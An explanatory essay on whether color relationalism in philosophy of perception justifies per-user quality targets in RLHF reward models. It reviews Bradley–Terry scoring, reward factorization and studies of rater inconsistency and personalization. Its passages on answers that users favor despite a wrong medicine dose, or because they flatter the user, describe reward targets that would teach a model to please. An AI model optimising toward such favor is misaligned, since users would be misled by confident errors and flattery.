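# Color relationalism as a justification for per-user quality targets in reward models

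## What color relationalism says and what a per-user reward model learns

Color relationalism is the view in the philosophy of perception that a thing has its color only in relation to a perceiver and viewing conditions, much as a woman is a sister only in relation to a sibling. If this view is right, two people can look at the same paint chip in the same light, see different colors, and both see it correctly.

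Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score AI answers. They use the scores to train the system that writes the answers, or to choose among several answers it has written. The raters who supply these judgments often disagree, and the standard reward model combines their conflicting judgments into a single score for everybody. Someone who finds relationalism convincing about color may suspect that this is the same mistake as insisting that only one of the two people sees the chip's real color. On this view, an AI answer is good only relative to a particular user, and a reward model should score it by that user's own standard.

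### How comparisons become a score

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method developers use to adjust a language model after its initial training on text. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the method into four steps. First, raters rank several answers to a prompt by a criterion such as harmfulness. If more than one rater has ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, perhaps by majority vote. They then train a reward model on the results. The reward model can score any answer, including ones no rater has seen. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

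Training the reward model takes a rule for turning choices into numbers, since a rater who prefers one answer to another has not said by how much. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates to 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two answers to it, and r(x,y) for the score of an answer. Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of one point gives the leading answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Only the gap counts: add ten points to every answer and no prediction changes. So a score has no natural zero, and a high one means that an answer would probably beat its rivals, which is compatible with all of them being poor.

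Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the raters' recorded choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) write the quantity to minimize as the average, over all recorded comparisons, of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The term for each comparison is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher.

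If a share p of raters prefers y1, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(p/(1 − p)). A 70–30 split gives a gap of about 0.85, and an even split gives none. Lee and colleagues illustrate the even split with one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The model ends up scoring the two answers about the same, which suits neither user. The 70–30 case is worse in one respect, because the gap would be exactly the same if every rater wavered and chose y1 seven times in ten, so the scores can't be used to tell divided raters from undecided ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a related failure in its experiments, where Bradley–Terry and other standard methods could not distinguish a unanimous preference from a mere majority. It attributes this to the methods' assumption that disagreement is noise. *Label from Somewhere* (2026)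 makes the more general criticism that the loss functions at the center of these pipelines assume a single target on which all judgments are commensurable.

### A score for each user

A per-user reward function adds the user to the formula. It gives r_u(x,y), the score of answer y to prompt x for user u. One could train a whole separate model for each person, but people leave too little data behind. In PRISM, one of the datasets that Lee and colleagues use, the average user has 5.7 conversations. A common way around this is reward factorization, in which users share most of the machinery:

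r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y) = w_u,1 φ_1(x,y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x,y).

Each φ_k scores the answer on one aspect, and the score is the same for everyone. The weights w_u are specific to each user, are never negative, and add up to one.

Suppose answers are scored on two aspects, formality and warmth. A formal answer scores 2 and 0, and a casual answer scores 0 and 2. User A weights the aspects 0.8 and 0.2, so the formal answer gets 1.6 and the casual one 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a 77 percent chance of choosing the formal answer. User B's weights are reversed, so B has a 23 percent chance of choosing it. A pooled model would score the two answers equally.

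No one specifies the aspects in advance. The φ functions start random, and training adjusts them and the weights together until they predict the recorded choices well, so "formality" is at best a name someone gives a learned pattern afterwards. For a new user, the method of Lee and colleagues estimates weights from a small set of past comparisons. Their own contribution is to represent each user's preferences as a probability distribution instead of a point, so that uncertain estimates influence training less.

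Two features of this design bear on the comparison with color. First, because the weights are never negative, an answer that wins on every aspect wins for every user. Users can differ over how much an aspect matters, but the model cannot represent them as disagreeing about how an answer scores on it. Second, each user still gets one number per answer. The RLHF Book's lecture points out that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences only under certain conditions, such as transitivity, and that practically none of these hold in RLHF because preferences shift with framing and have several dimensions. A per-user model no longer averages across people, but it still averages over the variation within each person's preferences.

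### Forecasting what a user favors and calling it quality

Lee and colleagues judge their method by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share in which r_u gives the user's chosen answer the higher score. This measures how well r_u predicts the user's choices. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether the chosen answers were better.

A developer might mean either of two things by r_u. It may be a forecast that this user will probably pick this answer. Or it may be a per-user quality target, in which case the score is supposed to measure how good the answer is, and the user's favoring it is what makes it good for that user. The opposite of a per-user target is a pooled target, a single standard for everybody that developers estimate from all the raters' judgments together. The formula, data and training procedure can be identical whether r_u is a forecast or a target. A developer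 with a pooled target might even want per-user forecasts, to correct for individual raters' habits before combining their judgments. The last of Coyne's steps, training a language model to raise r_u, is what commits a developer to a per-user target, because it means acting as though the user's favor were the thing worth having.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what people in the community think. Or they may have authority, in which case their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not it tracks any further standard. A forecast uses ratings as evidence about a preference. The per-user target comes closer to treating them as authoritative, since the user's rating settles how good the answer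 is. But Coyne grants authority only to random or representative groups, something like a miniature legislature, and finds it implausible that a lone rater has any merely by being a rater. A user who judges an answer to her own question surely has a better claim to authority than a contractor who judges answers to other people's, but that claim still needs an argument. Forecasting needs no such argument, and nobody needs the philosophy of color to defend it.

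### One chip and two greens

Jonathan Cohen's *The Red and the Real* (2009) is the fullest recent defense of color relationalism. Cohen gives being a sister as an example of a relational property, and being cubical as an example of a property that is not relational. A rough test is whether a thing could lose the property if only its surroundings changed. A cube would still be cubical whatever happened to the things around it, but a teacher who never had a student would not be a teacher. Relationalists hold that being red is relational, like being a teacher. On this view, colors can still be real and persist when nobody is looking. A relationalist can hold that a tomato in a world without minds is red because it would look red to suitable observers if there were any.

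Cohen argues from variation in how things look, and unique green is among his best cases. Unique green is the green that appears neither bluish nor yellowish. People with normal color vision do not agree about where it lies. Depending on the observer, the light that looks unique green has a wavelength anywhere from 490 to 520 nanometers, because eyes differ in the pigment of the lens and the macula and in the light their receptors absorb. A light of 505 nanometers can look plain green to one person and bluish green to another. Cohen also discusses a case of Mark Kalderon's, in which a single chip looks pure green to Norm and yellowish green to Norma. Suppose that both pass the standard tests of color vision and that they stand in the same light. Cohen's argument then has four steps:

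1. One stimulus has several distinguishable effects on perceivers: the chip looks pure green to Norm and yellowish green to Norma.
2. There is no independent, well-motivated reason to think that just one of these appearances is correct.
3. Without such a reason, it is better to accept all the appearances than to stipulate a winner.
4. The best way to accept them all is to relativize color. The chip is pure green for Norm and yellowish green for Norma.

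The first step is a matter of measurement, and few dispute it. The argument depends mostly on the second. Cohen is asking what would make one observer right, not how anyone could find out which one is. The majority is an obvious candidate, and he answers it with phenol, which apparently tastes bitter to about seventy percent of people and has no taste to the rest. If the majority settled the matter, surgery on enough people could stop phenol from being bitter without changing the phenol. Another candidate is the Standard Observer, which the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1931. It averages the results of two experiments and differs significantly from most human visual systems, perhaps from as many as ninety percent of them. The commission recommends a different standard for larger stimuli. These standards are good tools for matching paints and lights, but Cohen argues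 that a tool chosen for convenience cannot determine who sees correctly. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert reply that Norm is right if the chip is in fact pure green. Cohen thinks this only restates what needed explaining.

A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the third step does not follow from the second. The two reports intuitively conflict, so at most one is correct. If at least one is correct, then exactly one is, even if nobody can ever tell which. Such ignorance would not be very strange, since the only test for the exact shade of a chip is how it looks to people. Cohen bases the third step on a preference for avoiding arbitrary stipulation. He concedes that this principle is poorly understood, that other considerations can override it, and that he has nothing to add in its defense. His argument is therefore an inference to the best account of the facts and falls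 well short of a proof.

The fourth step also has a serious rival. Kalderon thinks that the chip has many colors at once, none of which depends on an observer, and that Norm's visual system picks up one while Norma's picks up another. On this view, both appearances are correct without color being relative to the observer. Cohen objects by imagining two creatures with the same receptors but different processing further along. They would pick up exactly the same properties of the chip, but he argues that it would look different in color to them. The reviewer notes that Cohen needs an imaginary case because the ordinary variation among humans fits Kalderon's view as well as Cohen's.

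### What each view makes of Norm and Norma

On the naive view, the chip has only one color, so Norm and Norma really disagree and at least one of them is mistaken. Norma misperceives the chip if it is pure green, Norm does if it is yellowish green, and perhaps both do.

Relationalism attributes many color properties to the chip where the naive view attributes one. The chip is both *pure green for Norm* and *yellowish green for Norma*, and these are different properties. In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen compares this to being a teacher, since the fact that Aristotle taught Alexander neither requires nor rules out that he taught Cleopatra. Norm's report, understood as a report about how the chip is related to Norm, is true, and Norma can accept it without giving up her own.

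Relativism about truth is easy to run together with this. It keeps a single property, being pure green, and lets the truth of a statement vary instead. "The chip is pure green" is true relative to Norm and false relative to Norma, so the two really do contradict each other although neither has slipped up. (Cohen uses the word "relativism" differently, for the claim that there are only colors-for-perceivers, whatever it is that makes them up.)

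If quality is relational, it can be a fact that an answer is good for user A. User B can state that fact, a developer can act on it, and a model can estimate it correctly or incorrectly. The per-user target r_u treats quality this way, as a relation that includes the user. Under relativism about truth, A and B would face only one question, whether the answer is good, and they would still disagree about it.

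### The same steps for ratings of AI answers

A limited search found no published work that argues from color relationalism to per-user rewards, so the argument that follows is a reconstruction. The general idea of learning about value from color is old, though. Cohen notes that Hume modeled the metaphysics of value on the metaphysics of color, and Cohen hopes that the lessons of color will carry over to aesthetic and moral properties. He adds that they may not if the facts about those properties differ from the facts about color in relevant respects.

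The view in machine learning closest to color relationalism is perspectivism about data. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) observes that raters can classify the same object differently without any of them being wrong. In the weak version of its proposal, researchers collect many labels for each object and then reduce them to one, while in the strong version they keep all the labels through training and testing. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes between kinds of task. When an answer can be verified, raters differ in competence, so it makes sense to weight them by accuracy. When disagreement follows partisanship, race or gender, the paper takes it to reflect real differences in evaluation and recommends predictions that depend on who the rater is. Perspectivism therefore goes roughly as far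 as Cohen's third step, and relationalism would add an account of how the conflicting labels can all be right.

Put in terms of ratings, the argument goes like this:

1. One answer to one prompt draws different judgments from different users.
2. There is no independent, well-motivated reason to think that just one of these judgments is correct.
3. Without such a reason, it is better to accept all the judgments than to stipulate a winner.
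4. The best way to accept them all is to treat quality as a relation between an answer and a user. A reward model should therefore score the answer separately for each user.

The first step is plainly true of the raw data, but it supports the argument only if the differences reflect users' lasting preferences rather than slips or passing moods. As for the second step, machine learning has its own standard observers. Coyne reports that the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, described itself as aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences, and counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but, like the 1931 observer, it gives no reason to think that a rater who disagrees is mistaken.

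But many answers also have an independent standard, something besides anyone's reaction that makes a judgment of them right or wrong. The chip had no such standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts responses into clearly good, clearly bad, mixed and subjective. A response with a factual error counts as clearly bad, and according to the paper, wide variation in its ratings is harder to attribute to legitimate differences of preference. The paper's example of a subjective case is an AI that declines to answer a controversial question. One person may find the refusal suitably cautious and another may find it evasive. The second step is plausible for the refusal but false for the factual error.

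Kalderon's rival to the fourth step also applies here, and the factorized reward model looks much like it. The φ scores are the same for every user. If they track features such as length or formality, then the answer simply has those features, and users respond to them in different proportions. Only the weights that combine the aspects into an overall verdict depend on the user. A relationalist about quality can accept this, but the argument, even if it succeeds, makes only the verdict relative to the user, not the underlying features.

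The four steps do not justify the per-user target without a further premise, that favoring stands to quality as looking green stands to being green. For Cohen, a thing is green for a perceiver in given circumstances just when it looks green to that perceiver in those circumstances, apart from cases that one has principled grounds to set aside. The per-user target replaces "green" with "good" and "looks" with "favors". But a property can be relational without depending on anyone's reaction. One of Cohen's own examples is being nutritious to a creature with a certain metabolism, which does not depend on whether the creature likes the taste. An answer could likewise be good for one user and bad for another because of what each of them needs, whichever answers they favor.

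## Checking whether rater disagreement is like variation in color vision

The case for per-user targets depends on two assumptions about Norm and Norma. The first is that each would see the same color as before if an experimenter showed them the chip again in the same light. The second is that nothing apart from how the chip looks to people seems to show that either of them is wrong. Both assumptions may fail for AI answers, because a rater might score the same answer differently next week and many answers contain claims that anyone can look up. A developer can check whether ratings are stable by asking people twice. To check for an independent standard, the developer has to ask what, besides anyone's reaction, would count against a judgment.

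### Repeat settings of unique green

An experimenter finds a person's unique green by having them adjust a light or choose from a series of chips. The spread of settings from 490 to 520 nanometers doesn't by itself show that people differ, because each observer's settings might vary over the whole range from one trial to the next. In that case, Norm's and Norma's settings would be random draws from the same distribution, and Norm's vision would have no stable feature for the chip's color to be relative to.

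Repeat trials rule out the possibility that differences between observers are only noise. Vision scientists generally find that one observer's settings fall much closer together than the settings of different observers, and some causes of the differences between observers, such as the pigment of the lens, change only slowly. Cohen's *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited* describes the variation between people but gives no figures for repeat settings, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. His argument works only if the gap is large enough that two people's settings remain different across repeat trials.

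The same chip can look different to the same person at different times. In Cohen's example, it looks unique green against one background but not against another. He compares this to variation between people and between species (pigeons need four primary lights to match any color, while humans need three), and he thinks their similarity strengthens his argument. But variation with the background is orderly. If the old background is restored, other things equal, the chip looks unique green again, so a relationalist can say under which conditions it has which color. If a rater gives an answer 10 points on Monday and 100 on Thursday, and nothing relevant has changed, the relationalist can only relativize the answer's quality to the day. Knowing an answer's quality for someone on Monday is of little use in a reward model, which has to score answers that the person will read later.

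### How much of a disagreement is personal

Take an invented example. Many users rate the same answers twice, some weeks apart. Each user's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, and the ratings of two different users correlate at 0.4. Write a rating as a sum:

rating = S_i + P_ui + N_uit.

S_i is the part of a rating of answer i that all users share. P_ui is the part that is specific to user u and stays the same every time, and N_uit is noise that varies from one occasion t to another. If the ratings are scaled so that their total variance is 1, and S, P and N are uncorrelated, then the correlation between two sets of ratings is the variance of the parts they share. Ratings from two different users share only S, so their correlation of 0.4 is the variance of S. Ratings from one user on two occasions share S and P, so their correlation of 0.5 leaves a variance of 0.1 for P. The remaining 0.5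 is the variance of N.

When two users rate the same answer differently, the difference comes from P (stable personal differences) and N (noise), which together make up 60 percent of the variance. Only a sixth of that is P, and the rest depends on the day they were asked. If each user's two sets of ratings instead correlated at 0.95, users would disagree with one another just as much, but 55 percent of the variance would be stable and personal and 5 percent would be noise. Lasting differences would then make up eleven-twelfths of the disagreement. Judgments of unique green are presumably closer to this second case. The amount of disagreement between people therefore can't show by itself whether there are personal standards to learn.

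The split also limits what a per-user reward model can gain. If a model knows a share v of the variance perfectly and everything follows a normal distribution, the chance that it correctly predicts which of two answers a user will rate higher is

1/2 + arcsin(√v)/π.

A perfect pooled model predicts S, so v is 0.4 and its accuracy is 72 percent. A perfect per-user model also predicts P, which raises v to 0.5 and accuracy to 75 percent, a gain of three percentage points. With the retest correlation of 0.95, perfect personalization would raise accuracy from 72 percent to 93 percent.

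A real retest would probably make raters' tastes look somewhat more stable than they are, because raters who remember their first scores may repeat them just to be consistent.

### Scores for the same answer on two occasions

Direct evidence about repeated ratings is scarce because people who build preference datasets seldom ask anyone to rate the same answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, which holds the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries. They paired scores that the same person had given to answers to nearly identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (about 20 percent) were inconsistent. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their own pairs. These figures can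 both hold only if a minority of raters supplied a large share of the consistent pairs.

In most of the 136 pairs, a person gave different scores to different answers, which doesn't show inconsistency. PRISM asks people to score several models' answers to one prompt. The prompts were identical in 135 of the pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. Requiring that the same model wrote both answers leaves 44 pairs, in which the scores differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of about 35. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 points once and 15 another time.

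These 44 pairs show that raters sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often, because the paper doesn't report how many identical items raters scored alike. Without that number, we can't calculate a retest correlation from these data to use in the formula above. The filters also require the same prompt, answer and model, but not the same earlier conversation. One rater gave the same "You're welcome" message 100 and 50 points, perhaps because the advice before it was better the first time.

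Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by what they thought had gone wrong. They put 25 down to *non-attitudes*, in which a person with no real preference supplies a number because the task requires one. They classed 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form from whatever strikes them at that moment. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. All 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like were non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs involving subjective questions, values or writing tasks were. But the coders judged whether a preference was plausible partly by the pair's content, so some of this pattern comes from the coding.

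The constructed preferences matter more for per-user targets, since few people want personalized greetings. In one of these cases, a person asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and got a noncommittal answer. The same rater scored this answer twice, at 87 and 54. The rater may have seen it as both cautious and evasive, so when two people disagree over which of these an answer is, it doesn't necessarily mean they have different standards.

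The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, is less relevant to the question, because its raters judged how harmful a prompt was and saw no answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated. In four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. The useful evidence comes from the other three pairs, whose prompts make the same request in different words. In those pairs, 70.8 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

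Some of this variation is systematic, like the change in how a color chip looks against a new background. The reactor request averaged 79.6 in its first wording and 64.7 in its second, so the change in wording shifted ratings in a common direction. In the other two pairs, the averages differed by about one point or less, but in one of those pairs more than a fifth of the ratings differed by over 30 points between wordings. Individual changes in opposite directions must have canceled out, as noise would.

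Ghafouri and colleagues also compare how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Most people varied less within themes than chance would predict, which suggests that their ratings have some structure. The steadier half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest, so dropping the less steady raters would raise the average rating. But the measure doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, so a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will appear less consistent than one who gives them all 90.

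### Whether a user's past choices improve predictions

A person can have lasting tastes that show up across many answers even if they never see the same one twice. In that case their past choices should help to predict their later ones, beyond what everyone's choices already predict. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a reward model to measure this. Its score is

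r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x,y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and an answer. The columns of V are a few directions in that space, and they serve as the aspects φ_k of a factorized model. The weights w̄ are common to all users, and δ_u is user u's adjustment to them. Unlike the weights in the model of Lee and colleagues, these may be negative, so the model can represent one user as liking exactly what another dislikes. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero to get a pooled model, and compared its accuracy on held-out choices with that of the full model.

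They tried this on 200 users of Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. The typical user in the sample had made 225 usable comparisons. The per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The common weights raised accuracy from about 64 percent, for the existing reward model, to about 67 percent. So what the model learned from these users' choices was common to them.

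The training procedure penalizes large personal terms, so it may have shrunk them too much. Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty and measured a gain of −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain when they looked only at users with at least 200 comparisons, or at least 250. In another test, they held 60 users back from training. The common weights predicted 66.6 percent of these users' choices. Fitting a personal term to five comparisons from each user lowered this to 65.4 percent, and fitting it to fifty gave 66.1 percent.

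A method that can't detect personal tastes would produce the same null, so the researchers planted some. They made up 60 users with known and often opposite tastes, and had them all judge the same pool of answers. For 37 percent of the pairs of answers, one user preferred the answer that another rejected. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 percent of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 percent. Over four runs, a user's own direction beat the direction of another, randomly chosen user by about 0.40 in accuracy. The same comparison gave approximately 0.00 on PRISM and Community Alignment. (The 0.40 should not be set directly against the −0.0007, which compares the full model with the pooled one.)

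Made-up users with clear-cut tastes might be unusually easy to learn, so Eldagla and colleagues ran another control with real answer pairs from PRISM. They removed any existing preference along one chosen direction and added an artificial one, positive for half of the users and negative for the other half. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy was 54 percent without the added preference and 83 percent with it. A small number of comparisons per user is therefore enough to find a personal preference of this kind.

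But the added preference was strong. Even at the lowest strength the researchers tried, it was half as long as the typical difference between two answers. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would carry only 1/64 of its length. Real tastes could be much weaker, or might not lie along a single direction, as when someone detests a particular phrase or wants short answers about cooking and long ones about history. The list e(x,y) also comes from a reward model trained to give everyone the same score, so it may have lost some of what users disagree about. Even with the made-up users, the method matched only about half to their own tastes. Eldagla and colleagues therefore claim only that their method found no reliable benefit on two datasets with one underlying model, and they don't conclude that individual preferences are absent.

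The invented example suggests that if 10 percent of the variance were personal and the model had learned all of it, accuracy would have risen by about three points. The null result excludes a gain that large, which is far outside the reported margin. But a model that learned only a small fraction of the personal variance could easily have shown no measurable gain.

### Reported gains from personalized reward models

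Other researchers report that personalization works, but at least one very high accuracy figure came from a formatting bug. LoRe, an earlier method with the same basic structure, reached about 98 percent accuracy on held-out choices of real users with its published code. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the existing reward model.

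*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim. Its method uses a user's past comparisons to adjust some of the reward model's internal weights before the model scores a new answer, and the paper reports up to 5.85 percentage points more accuracy than the best competing methods. That figure is a maximum, and the competitors include other personalized models, so it doesn't isolate what a user's history adds to a pooled model. A gain of that size over a good pooled model would be strong evidence against the null result if it held up with real users, but at least one of the datasets, UF-P-2, has simulated users whose preferences were assigned by researchers. On UF-P-2, one model got 48.44 percent of its own training comparisons right without any user history and 97.06 percent with it. A pooled model should score near chance when users are designed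 to have opposing preferences that cancel out. In PRISM, by contrast, Eldagla and colleagues' common direction alone predicted 63 percent of held-out choices.

Wang and colleagues also give a general reason to be careful with such gains. Many personalized models take a user's past comparisons as part of their input. The researchers swapped the labels in these comparisons, so that each chosen answer became the rejected one, as if the user had the opposite taste. The models still kept 85.95 percent of their initially correct predictions. Accuracy dropped sharply without the history, so the models did use it, but apparently they relied on other cues, such as what the user tended to ask about. A model can therefore predict better from a user's history without having learned what the user prefers.

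Simulated users are more of a problem when they supply the whole benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that came with a list of what the user wanted covered. A language model wrote one answer to follow the list and another to avoid it. Five annotators scored how well each answer met the list, and gave the compliant answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. The best reward model picked the compliant answer 75.94 percent of the time in its best domain. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can identify what a user would want, but it can't show that users have stable tastes, because the list stays fixed and no user chooses between the answers. The noncompliant answers also scored somewhat lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could beat chance by judging general quality alone.

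A limited search found no other result with real users that clearly contradicts Eldagla and colleagues. The stability of personal standards for AI answers is therefore largely unmeasured, and the available evidence gives little reason to assume that they are as stable as color vision. A developer could measure this stability fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

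Even if raters passed a retest, their disagreement would still differ from variation in color vision in one way. Everyone who sets unique green is answering the same question, because the term is defined as a green that is "neither bluish nor yellowish." Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both could rate consistently, and a per-user model would learn two stable standards even though the raters had only read the instruction differently. Rewriting the instruction might remove their disagreement, but rewording the definition of unique green would not remove the one between Norm and Norma.

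### An independent standard for three answers

Suppose, then, that a user's judgments are perfectly stable. Whether this user could be mistaken depends on what they are judging.

A wrong medicine dose is the easiest case. A user asks how often to take a painkiller, and the answer is every two hours, though the package leaflet specifies every six. The user likes the answer because it is short and confident, and still likes it when asked again a month later. The user passes the stability check but is wrong, because the leaflet and the trials and poisoning cases behind it don't depend on how anyone rates the answer. The right dose may vary between people with body weight or kidney disease, but, like whether a food is nutritious, it depends on the person's body and not on what the person favors.

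Disagreement about the tone of a condolence letter is much more like disagreement about the color chip. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a colleague whose father has died and gets two drafts, a plain one of four sentences and a warm one that speaks at length about grief. This user always prefers the plain draft, and another user always prefers the warm one. There is no leaflet to show that either user is mistaken, and etiquette books or the majority of letter writers would be no better at showing this than the Standard Observer is for color.

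A letter that gets the father's name wrong, though, is bad whatever the user thinks of it. A user who loves the warm draft may also be wrong about how the colleague will take it. So even where relationalism about tone looks right, the letter's quality may be relative to the user and the colleague together.

Ratings of advice about a quarrel mix factual beliefs with personal priorities. For example, a user has fallen out with her sister over an unpaid loan and asks what to do. One answer advises her to apologize for the way she asked for the money, and the other advises her to insist on repayment. People may disagree over these answers partly because they disagree about facts, such as whether the sister understood the money to be a loan and whether she would respond to an apology by paying. The choice also depends on how much the user cares about the money compared with the peace, and nobody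 else's ranking of these is obviously the correct one. A preference for one answer reflects both the beliefs and the priorities, and the rating doesn't show which decided it. The user may also just like to hear that she was in the right. Retesting doesn't separate these influences, since people can be as steady in a false belief about their sister as in a preference for peace.

### Whether one rater may simply be right

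For both the letter and the quarrel, someone could object that there is a right answer we don't know. Byrne and Hilbert (2017) make this reply to the argument from variation in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*. The argument assumes that Norm sees the chip correctly if and only if Norma does, and they find no reason to accept that. If the chip is unique green, Norm sees it correctly, and Norma is wrong only about the yellowish tinge. Things often look different from how they are, and when two people disagree about whether a picture hangs straight, nobody doubts that it either does or doesn't.

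Byrne and Hilbert accept that it may be impossible to find out that Norm is the one who is right, but they point out that this would leave people ignorant only of the exact shade. People would still know that lemons are yellow and that peas are yellowish green. Cohen himself isn't convinced that unknowable facts about color are objectionable. Byrne and Hilbert also think his argument by elimination skips the simplest candidate, which is that Norm is right without being any more normal than Norma. The candidates Cohen rejects are all ways of deciding who counts as normal.

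Cohen still wants to know what would make Norm right, and in his paper on perceptual variation he considers where such an unknown fact might be found. Science only partly understands the causal path from chip to experience, but even if we knew the full causal histories of Norm's and Norma's experiences, we would still have to choose between them. Evolution doesn't single one out either, since our ancestors looked at things in many lights and against many backgrounds. Having another sense for color, which could check vision as touch can check the shapes we see, might not help, because that sense could also vary among people or agree with neither Norm nor Norma. People have looked for a deciding fact for several hundred years without finding one, and Cohen takes this failure as good, though defeasible, evidence that there isn't one.

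Cohen allows that the reply works for some properties. If two thermometers disagree, there is presumably a fact about the temperature, whether or not anyone knows it. But if Pam finds a joke funny and Sam doesn't, it would be strange to insist that one of them is right about whether it is really funny. It is funny to Pam and not to Sam. Cohen thinks color is like funniness, and that his opponents treat it too much like temperature.

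Ratings of AI answers include both kinds of disagreement. Disagreement about the dose is like two thermometers giving different readings, and it is easy to settle because the leaflet in the box with the tablets states the correct dose. Byrne and Hilbert's view fits this case without its awkward claim that some of the facts are unknowable.

Cohen has a stronger case than Byrne and Hilbert about the tone of the letter, and his advantage is larger here than it is with color. Byrne and Hilbert can name a physical property for Norm to be right about, which is how the surface reflects light, and human vision seems well suited to detecting it. It is hard to think of anything in a letter that is related to good tone in the way reflectance is related to green. Their view that a chip has one color also fits common sense. Few people are as confident that one of two decent condolence letters has the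 better tone regardless of who sends it and who receives it.

Byrne and Hilbert's reply is strongest for the quarrel. Cohen's evidence against a hidden fact is that a long search failed to find one, and nobody has made such a search here. A rater who reads about the loan for a few minutes and can't say which advice is better has hardly begun to look. The missing facts are also ordinary. The sister knows whether she understood the money to be a loan, and a phone call might settle it. When raters disagree because they lack these facts, one of them may be right about the sister, and a reward model that scores the advice by each rater's own standard will treat the other's mistake as a difference in taste. Cohen's treatment of the joke fits only the disagreement that would remain if the raters knew everything the sister knows.

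## Whether indexing quality to users removes disagreement or renames it

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, read the same answer. Ana says it is good, and Ben says it isn't. If an answer is simply good or not good, they contradict each other. A per-user target replaces this single property with a relation, so Ana's judgment becomes *good for Ana* and Ben's becomes *not good for Ben*. These two judgments are compatible, as Norm's and Norma's reports about the chip are on the relationalist view.

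People can still contradict each other about what is good for any one user. In *Redder and Realer*, a reply to two critics of his book, Cohen makes this point about color. A thing can be red for one observer and green for another, but it can't be both red and green all over for one observer in one set of circumstances. Likewise, an answer can't be both good and not good for Ana at the same moment, so Ben could disagree with Ana about what is good for her, though that isn't what the two of them thought they were disagreeing about.

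### What Ana and Ben take themselves to disagree about

In the philosophy of language, *contextualism* is the view that a remark such as "This is delicious" implicitly means that the food tastes good to the speaker or the speaker's group. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, says that this view has a problem of "lost disagreement". If I say that apples taste good to me and you say that they don't taste good to you, we disagree no more than if I said my name is John and you said yours isn't. Yet people do answer "That's false" when someone calls apples delicious, which would be a strange reply to someone who had only reported liking them.

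Color words raise the same problem. In *Colour Relationalism, Contextualism, and Self-Locating Contents*, Allen (2011) imagines that John calls an apple pure red and Jane replies that no, it is red-yellow. Jane might mean that the apple isn't pure red for her or for a statistically normal perceiver, but John didn't say it was. She might instead mean that it isn't pure red for John. That would contradict him, but it is almost certainly false, and she can't infer it from the apple being red-yellow for her. None of these readings gives Jane a sensible way of contradicting John.

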